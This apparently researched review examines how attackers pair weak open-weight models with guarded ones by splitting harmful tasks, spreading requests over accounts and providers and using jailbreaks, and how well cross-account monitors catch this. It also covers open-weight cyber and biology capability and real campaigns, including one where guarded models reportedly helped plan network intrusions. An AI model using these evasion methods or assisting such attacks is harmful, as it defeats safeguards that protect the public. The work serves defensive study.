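In the last filter, weaker open-weight models got roughly 95% of the questions Claude had refused right at least twice in five runs. Random guessing among four options would do that for about 37% of them. GPT-4.1's wording may have given some answers away, but a substitute could apparently answer most of the questions Claude refused in this set.

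Some substitutes could answer even the surviving 50 questions. Two of the three models that supplied the agreed answers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, came from open-weight families. The benchmark measures how much a guarded model helps an attacker who has only a small open-weight model, but in 2025 some attackers could already have used a better one.

### Refusal rates and uplift

Brown and colleagues had the attacker use Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to split each question into harmless-looking ones, send them to a guarded model and work out an answer from the replies. They compared this with asking the guarded model directly and with four kinds of jailbreak, and allowed each attack 12 requests per question. The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions that each method answered correctly. For the splitting attack, it shows the better of two versions they developed. The last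 column subtracts 30 points, because Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it did all the work itself.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Question split up | Gain over asking directly | Uplift over the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 | 49 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 43 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 51 | 36 |
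| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 | 38 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 32 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 | 17 | 52 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 4 | 51 |

GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to about 51%, which looks like the most alarming result, overstates the help the attacker received, because Brown and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that refused every question would score zero, whereas a guess has a 25% chance of being right. An attacker whom GPT-5 refused could have guessed or asked the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 therefore added about 21 points to the weak model's score, or about 26 to the score expected from guessing.

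Ranking the models by uplift reverses the order. OpenAI's o3-mini barely changed when the attacker split the questions, because it had refused few of them whole, yet it gave the attacker about 51 points of uplift. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused the most, gave the least. Their safeguards still worked on the smaller questions, of which GPT-5 answered only 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%. Brown and colleagues found that success under this attack closely followed the share of smaller questions that a model would answer. Strict refusal appears to have removed much of the attacker's benefit, although it did not stop the attack.

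On ordinary WMDP questions, which guarded models answer freely, splitting produced worse results than asking directly. Splitting helps because it avoids refusals, so an attacker with a working jailbreak may do better using that instead. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, the best jailbreak beat splitting by five to seven points. Against GPT-5, the best jailbreak reached only 19%, and splitting did far better. This fits the expectation that attackers will turn to combinations of models as jailbreaks become harder.

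The uplift shrinks when the attacker starts with a stronger model. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with several large open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger version of the attacker's original model, scored 68% with no help, which is more than the small version scored with GPT-5. GPT-5 raised the larger model's score to 78%, and Gemini 2.5 raised it to 88%. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5, although Gemini added 12 points. Qwen3-235B's score may be inflated, because the filters kept only questions on which a Qwen3 model had agreed with two others. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but it had refused many of the questions itself, and an attacker can usually remove refusals from an open-weight model.

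These results partly support both of the competing views of safeguards. GPT-5's refusals denied an attacker with a small model help that mattered, but an attacker with Qwen3-235B already had most of what GPT-5 refused to provide, at least on these questions.

With only 50 questions, each question is worth two percentage points, and a score near 50% could easily shift by seven points in either direction on a different 50 of the same kind. The cybersecurity questions gave smaller gains, partly because guarded models refused fewer of them, and these results are more uncertain because there were only 15 questions.

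Multiple-choice questions also differ from real attacks in ways that adding more questions would not fix. A real attacker is not given four options, one of which is right, so a partial answer that rules out two options helps much more in a test than in a laboratory. Each question tests one piece of knowledge, but an attacker must also find out what they need to know, put the pieces in order and carry out the work. The scores are evidence that guarded models supply knowledge that a weak model lacks, but they don't show how many more attacks would succeed.

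### Tests with working code

Programming tasks avoid some of these problems, because researchers can run the result to check it. While preparing their study of unlinkable accounts, Sun and colleagues wrote 491 small cybersecurity tasks that two commercial models both refused. Their attacker had a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, with its refusal training removed. This model could not complete the tasks alone, so the attacker used it to plan each task and request the parts from a guarded service. In 262 cases (53%), the parts worked and the assembled program passed every test.

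Neither GPT-4's judgments nor lucky guesses could have inflated that figure. Sun and colleagues attribute the other 229 failures to code that did not work, which suggests that the guarded service rarely refused a part. GPT-5 had refused about half of the smaller biology questions, so safeguards may be easier to get around in programming, where most parts of a malicious program have ordinary uses. However, the tasks were synthetic, and each needed only two to six parts. Success meant producing a small program in a sealed test environment, which is much easier than breaking into a defended network.

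In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks from security competitions in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of a difficult subset by itself. It solved 37% to 40% of that subset when it directed several copies of the stronger, guarded GPT-5.2, none of which was given the whole task.

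This result is evidence about concealment more than about refusal. Competition exercises are legitimate, and the researchers treated them as forbidden only for the test, so a guarded model would not necessarily have refused them. The pair also ran in more elaborate software than gpt-oss-120b did alone, which may explain some of the gain.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless outputs can also strengthen the open-weight model itself. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that this closed about 40% of the measured capability gap between one open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

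### What monitoring catches

In 2025 Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that went through a user's whole history of 10 to 400 requests, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious and judged those together. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent, because the monitor did not lose old evidence as the history grew.

Most flags were still false alarms. When one in 400 of an attacker's requests was harmful and the developer wanted to catch 90% of the harm, a monitor that judged requests singly was right in 0.4% of the cases it flagged. The monitor with a memory was right in 18%, a large improvement, and did about as well when only one request in 4,000 was harmful. Brown and colleagues call the share of its flags that were wrong, more than four in five, a false-positive rate. That term normally means the share of innocent users whom a monitor flags, which a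 company would need to know before it banned anyone automatically. A human reviewer might cope with this proportion of wrong flags if there were few flags in all.

The 2025 tests measured whether the monitor recognised an attacker from a given history, but not how early. In those tests, all of an attacker's requests were also assumed to come from one account. The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues measured how early attacks were caught, and included attacks spread over several accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all attacks within a single conversation. It caught only about 20% of the same kind of attack spread over several accounts, at modest false-alarm rates, and the attacker could take more than twice as many actions before being caught. On average, the monitor caught single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access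 to the target, whereas an attacker using several accounts could get through almost the whole exploit first.

The new monitor sorts incoming requests from all users into groups with similar content. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic is delayed very little.

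With ten harmless conversations for every attack, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every attack, both monitors refused about 1.5% of the harmless ones, but the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%. At a more aggressive setting, the new monitor caught 85% while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9% to catch as many.

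The new monitor also detected attacks earlier, but still only after many harmful steps. On one of the study's measures, the attacker completed about 25 before the new monitor intervened, compared with 37 for a standard monitor, which also caught fewer attacks. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so some attackers counted as caught might have carried on.

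A false-alarm rate of 4.3% is also burdensome, because in a test with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, it would mean interfering with about 1,170 of the harmless ones. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the new monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. Fable 5's classifiers triggered about as often, but they passed conversations to a weaker model, which burdens users less than a refusal or a ban.

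The researchers then had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. The six made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, and 82% of the 644 in which they tried to deceive the monitor. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks it was not designed to catch, because people tend to try variants of the same jailbreak from one account after another. Brown and colleagues accept that someone who works hard enough at disguising a task can still complete part of it.

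Timing remains a weakness even when the whole attack takes place in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations with AI agents, some of which were harmful tasks split into parts. The paper's preferred monitors, which judge the agent's actions as well as people's requests, ranked a split-up harmful task as more suspicious than a harmless one about 95% of the time, which is very good by the usual standards.

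Pramod and colleagues then checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and its completion of the attacker's goal, a period that typically lasted ten messages. All 17 monitors did poorly by this measure on split-up tasks. An alarm before this period may interrupt honest work, and one that comes after the agent has sent stolen passwords to the attacker cannot get them back. A late alarm can still lead to a ban, which may prevent the next attack, but a developer needs better timing than these monitors had to stop the current one.

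### Separate accounts and separate companies

Monitors that compare accounts rely on an attack's pieces resembling one another more than they resemble honest requests. Two studies from the same group at Johns Hopkins University, four months apart, show how much the monitors' success depends on this.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) presented a monitor that uses no account information. It learns to recognise requests that tend to serve the same harmful purpose even when their subjects differ, and compares each new request with everything the service has received. The researchers trained and tested it on 3.6 million requests, using different harmful purposes for training and testing. TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful purposes and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Attackers who adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time.

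In August, Sun and colleagues ran TwinGate and seven other practical monitors on a harder test, in which honest users asked for exactly the same pieces of code as the attackers. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of the honest users' matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. At the setting that met both limits, every attack succeeded against TwinGate. Settings that met only the first limit blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the monitors, every method that met the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

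The two results are compatible. Most of the harmless requests in the April test came from general collections of instructions, so an unusual subject was itself a clue. The August test was designed to remove that clue. Real traffic probably falls between the two tests, since thousands of programmers ask for some of the steps in an attack every day, while hardly anyone asks for others. The August researchers had no data on how often real users make matching requests. They also adapted the other monitors to see only requests, whereas the one built by Brown and colleagues normally sees an agent's actions too.

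Reliable accounts would help a monitor a great deal. When Sun and colleagues simulated honest users who returned under stable, recognisable identities, an ideal monitor could stop every first attempt by blocking about 0.8% of matching requests. When honest users were as anonymous as attackers, it had to block 17.5%. But repeated attempts also weakened this protection. At the lower blocking rate, 37% of attackers succeeded within two attempts and 92% within sixteen. Stricter identity checks would slow such attackers down, but everyone else would lose some privacy.

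All these monitors watched the traffic of a single service. Liao and colleagues, who built another monitor that looks for requests with a shared purpose, note that it would have gaps in coverage if requests were spread over several providers. If three companies each receive a third of the requests, none of them has the evidence that their combined records would contain, and better identity checks at one company do not affect requests sent to the other two. Companies could narrow this gap by sharing information about suspicious users, but they could not close it for an attacker who combines a guarded model with an open-weight one, because the openly malicious part of the work happens on the attacker's own computer.

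## Measurements of how good the unguarded substitutes are

No company monitors what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private machine, so the main limit on the attacker is the model's ability. Government institutes and independent researchers now test leading open-weight models soon after release. They usually report how many months a model lags behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most estimates from 2026 are between four and eight months, but the lag on a particular dangerous task can be quite different.

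### How researchers calculate the lag

The usual method, which yaroslavvb (2026) sets out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, starts from the score S that an open-weight model achieved when it came out on date D. If T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least S, the lag is

D − T.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the index used there, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, rather than how long open-weight models will need to match the current leader.

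Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models since January had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on its general index. Epoch AI also calculates that the best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a gain of eight points takes about seven months rather than four.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have made their own estimates. The table draws on CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, it uses Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to particular closed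 models, and the lags in the two GLM-5.2 rows come from the models' release dates.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattack | About 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyberattack tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyberattack tasks | 4 |
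| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on whole simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 |

In 2025 AISI's internal tests had put the lag on cyberattack tasks at six to ten months, so by its measure the gap had narrowed.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by only six percentage points on a well-known public test of software repair, but by 36 points on a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The private test may also be harder, since easy tests show smaller differences between good models. Either way, estimates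 based on well-known public tests probably overstate how good the substitutes are.

However, CAISI switched off the filters that surround the closed models to measure their full ability. The public gets the filtered versions, so the open-weight model may already be the better tool for an attacker whom those filters stop.

### Why an average can mislead about one task

A model can score well in general and still be weak at the step that matters. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That same month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build an exploit (a working attack) from each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine.

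Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But the score gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable closed models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker with Kimi K3 therefore had a good substitute for these models in the early stages but not in the last. Refusals by the stronger models do the most good in this situation.

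In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Baptista and Chen reported its results for Reuters. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected users. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Within one release, the lag had vanished for finding flaws but remained substantial for exploiting them.

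GLM-5.3 used the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, which was released two months earlier. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that all the improvement came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that this training included practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer can evidently close much of the gap in one skill without waiting for its models to improve across the board, so how far they lag overall gives little warning of such a gain.

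Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, counted 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On this task, GLM-5.3 was less than five months behind. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from before Mythos Preview in overall cyberattack ability, so its exploit-building was more advanced than its other cyberattack skills.

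Models can also do better on tests of finding flaws by remembering the original code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and reviewed how GLM-5.3 found them. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model's memory of the original code had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The model might do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen. Irregular had also seen closed models use memory this way, so memory inflates the scores of both open-weight and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is unclear.

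### Attacks on whole networks

Real attackers have to string many steps together, and AISI tests whether models can do this on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the goal, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps.

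In July, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 also finished one of its ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. By then the best closed models were averaging 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished six and seven of their ten attempts.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on this network depends on the measure. The first open-weight model succeeded about three months after the first closed one. Kimi K3 matched the average progress of a closed model five months older, but had not yet matched Mythos Preview's reliability.

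How much reliability matters depends on the target. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, against about $85 for the closed models it compared them with. But the models began with a foothold inside the simulated network, nobody defended it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A company that notices the first failed attempt may prevent later ones.

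The newest closed models have pulled further ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the Elite category.

The closest comparison with an open-weight model comes from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multistage attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, so its average success rate was at most 23%. Irregular reported averages of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If Irregular used the same scenarios for all three models, GLM-5.3 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol and less than half as well as GPT-6 Astra. In tests from late 2026, long attacks are the clearest example of difficult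 work at which open-weight models still trail by a wide margin.

### Biology

The best-known comparison in biology is over a year old. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about troubleshooting and practical laboratory know-how, it scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then a leading closed model. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risk.

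The best models on that test, both open-weight and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Because their scores were so close to one another, o3's refusals withheld little of what this test measured. The test may also have been too easy to separate the best models, in which case it could have missed a gap on harder biological work.

For newer models, there is better public evidence about their willingness to answer sensitive questions than about their ability to answer them well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were right. On Olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5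 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. Its general scientific knowledge is therefore close to that of the closed models, but these scores can't be used to estimate any lag in weapons-related work. Even a good score on written questions may not translate into practical help. In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI help had no significant effect on novices' bench work.

### Unguarded versions and attempts to prevent them

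An attacker may not need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards to misuse it. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against guarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, GLM's developer, but their results are consistent with CAISI's and Irregular's.

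People who want a model without refusals can also look for one that someone else has already altered to remove them. Casper and colleagues reported that there are thousands of these models.

The number of these models is weak evidence about crime. Many people who dislike refusals write fiction or test their own company's security, and small, weak models may account for much of the total. Download counts would not solve this problem, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. Any public count also misses some of the most important models, because an attacker who alters a model privately has no reason to upload it, and copies shared privately leave no public record. Evidence about which models attackers use has to come from actual attacks.

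Researchers are trying to make open-weight models resist such changes. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome. Filtering the training data is the more durable approach, and its effects seem to last better when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a niche topic or a general habit such as refusing harmful requests. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

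It is uncertain whether filtering will work for the strongest models. They may infer dangerous knowledge from harmless material that passed the filter, and larger models may need stricter filtering. Even a modest obstacle could hinder someone with little skill or money, but it would hinder a group with its own engineers far less. Only one person has to succeed and share the result for others to use it.

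A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require registration for the models best at exploiting flaws. A staged release lets the developer look for problems while it can still change the model.

### Who can run the strongest open-weight models

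GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it would need about 700 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than a home computer has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in this compact format on data-centre chips. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights, would still need about 320 gigabytes at the same precision.

This barrier is lower than it looks, because attackers can rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. AISI's prices suggest that a long attack run costs less than a restaurant meal for two, or almost nothing with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who wants both privacy and the strongest open-weight model has to rent or buy a set of data-centre chips. Other attackers can wait for smaller models to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI, which collects its findings on its *Open-weight models* page, estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card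 match the best models from a year or less before.

The skill an attacker would need is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, but they knew what to ask for and how to check the results. AISI's simulated attacks start after somebody has gained access to the network, so they don't measure the skill needed to get in. By early October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI writer Nathan Lambert took this as an argument against banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that ability on tests does not immediately lead to harm, but a month is short, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran in private.

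### What a few months' delay is worth

If the safeguards on a leading model work, they keep a new ability from most attackers until an open-weight model has it. Defenders therefore gain roughly the length of the lag, which AISI describes as preparation time. How much a month helps them depends on how fast AI is improving and how fast they can act.

AISI tracks improvement by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. At the older rate, the 2025 lag of six to ten months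 meant tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. The lag had shortened, leaving defenders less time, but by this estimate the gap in ability had not narrowed, because models were improving faster.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how defenders can use such a delay. In April 2026 it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, and from then on the delay depended on Fable 5's safeguards. GLM-5.3's weights became available in late August, so the delay for exploit-building at the level of Mythos Preview lasted between four and five months.

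Fasano and colleagues reported that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Once it had the model, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

The total of 10,000 is the number of flaws found, not repaired. The software's maintainers still have to check each report, write a repair and test it.

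Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they install it. Working out an attack from a fix used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Epoch AI then showed that GLM-5.3 could do similar work on six Firefox releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn argues that deploying fixes is now the hard part.

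Suppose that finding a flaw takes one month, repairing it takes three and getting users to install the repair takes two. A five-month delay is then a month too short, and attackers with the new open-weight model can use the published repair as a guide. Shortening any stage by a month protects users as well as an extra month of delay would. If defenders cannot speed up these stages, safeguards only postpone attacks, which is still worthwhile if attacks during those months would have done serious damage. In biology this delay may be most of the benefit, since nobody can patch a human body, and vaccines and other countermeasures usually take longer than a few months to develop and distribute.

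Restricting a model also hurts defenders who are not selected for access. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Mozilla's month of repairs shows how much a strong model can help defenders who write their own software. The objection is stronger for hospitals, which have to wait for somebody else's repair and then install it.

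## Documented attackers who used more than one model

Evidence that real attackers substitute or combine models comes mostly from investigations by AI companies and security firms. Three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve more than one model, but none quite matches the laboratory experiments.

### A campaign that went ahead after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly wanted help editing status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns of propaganda and harassment against critics of the Chinese government. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a new campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who became Japan's first female prime minister.

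The draft plan had six elements, including posting negative comments about Takaichi, sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests. At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered every element except a proposal to spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

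An official might exaggerate in a status report, so OpenAI's investigators looked for traces of the campaign online. According to the report, the operation had launched several hashtags, including an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". They found the phrase on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside cartoons about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and American tariffs. The accounts' creation dates clustered around the same time. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* quoted Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, who said she saw no basis for the accusation. But the appearance of such a rare phrase at the time given in the status report is good evidence that the campaign took place.

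The sources are less clear about what the operators used instead of ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that the campaign probably used Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI was more cautious in its written report. In one monthly update, the user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was not specifically about the Takaichi campaign. Pixiv listed four of one account's five cartoons as AI-generated, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 produce text, so some other tool must have drawn them. The user also claimed that the province had 300 operators, who could have written a plan and some short comments without any AI. The operation continued after the refusal, but the evidence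 does not establish whether an open-weight model replaced ChatGPT.

### What the refusal may have cost

The campaign attracted almost no attention. By late November, no video on the YouTube channel OpenAI found had more than four views. Tweets typically got no response, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. The investigators probably missed part of the campaign, because the user said social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

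The refusal probably doesn't explain this failure, because some campaigns that had ChatGPT's help did just as badly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations, both probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about American technology policy. Most of their posts also got little or no response.

Some posts from a Russian operation in OpenAI's February report reached more people, apparently for reasons unrelated to the writing. The operation generated seven tweets with a single request, and investigators found six of them, each on a different account. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. The hard step in such campaigns seems to be finding an audience, which a language model can't supply. If so,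 the Takaichi campaign could manage without the help that ChatGPT refused to give.

The refusal may still have hindered the campaign. About two weeks passed before the user returned, and the missing Inner Mongolia element might mean the plan was weaker. But the operators might have needed those two weeks anyway, and a superior might have dropped the element for unrelated reasons. To measure the refusal's effect, an investigator would have to know how the same campaign would have gone with ChatGPT's advice, and they can't learn that from records of the actual campaign.

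OpenAI left the account open after the refusal, and the user came back with a document describing the operation, which gave the investigators a hashtag to search for. Banning the user in mid-October would have denied the operators editing help of little value and probably deprived OpenAI of its best evidence. OpenAI eventually banned the account.

### Two commercial models in one hacking campaign

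*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes an attacker who used two models side by side. From 11 January to 18 February 2026, the Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic into and out of a network, and its settings often include passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet and protected only with weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

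AWS found that the attacker used language models from at least two commercial providers. One model wrote most of the attacker's tools, planned attacks and served as a general assistant. The attacker consulted the other when they needed help moving through a victim's network. The attacker once submitted the entire layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems that the existing tools could not reach.

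AWS did not name the models, but independent researchers identified them as Claude and DeepSeek, according to the security newsletter Risky Bulletin. The security news site CyberInsider describes some of the evidence: an exposed server with over 1,400 files from what appears to be the same campaign. A program on the server sent information about victims' networks to both models, which returned attack plans and suggested which targets to try first. Risky Bulletin reports that the attacker also had DeepSeek write scripts for scouting networks and had Claude write others. These accounts do not establish which was the main model AWS described.

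In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the guarded model did only harmless work, but in the FortiGate campaign both models apparently helped to plan attacks on real victims. Both were commercial services, so their providers could have refused the requests or closed the accounts. AWS mentions no refusals and doesn't suggest that the attacker changed models to avoid one. The attacker may have wanted other suggestions when the first model's failed. If the researchers identified Claude correctly, a guarded model's safeguards failed to stop a good deal of plainly criminal work, and an attacker who can get that much help from a guarded model has little need of an unguarded one.

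AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium, and the models did not turn the attacker into an expert. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates or closed unnecessary services. The models wrote technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attack had failed. The attacker moved on to easier targets when defences were good. The attacker still did serious damage, stealing complete databases of login details from several organisations. The attacker also targeted their backups, which criminals often do before they lock a victim's files and demand a ransom.

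The models mainly helped the attacker work at a larger scale. CyberInsider reports that the logs from one part of the system list 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Few criminals working alone could have examined that many networks by hand. AWS thought that a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team, so the models also replaced some skill, mostly in writing routine tools.
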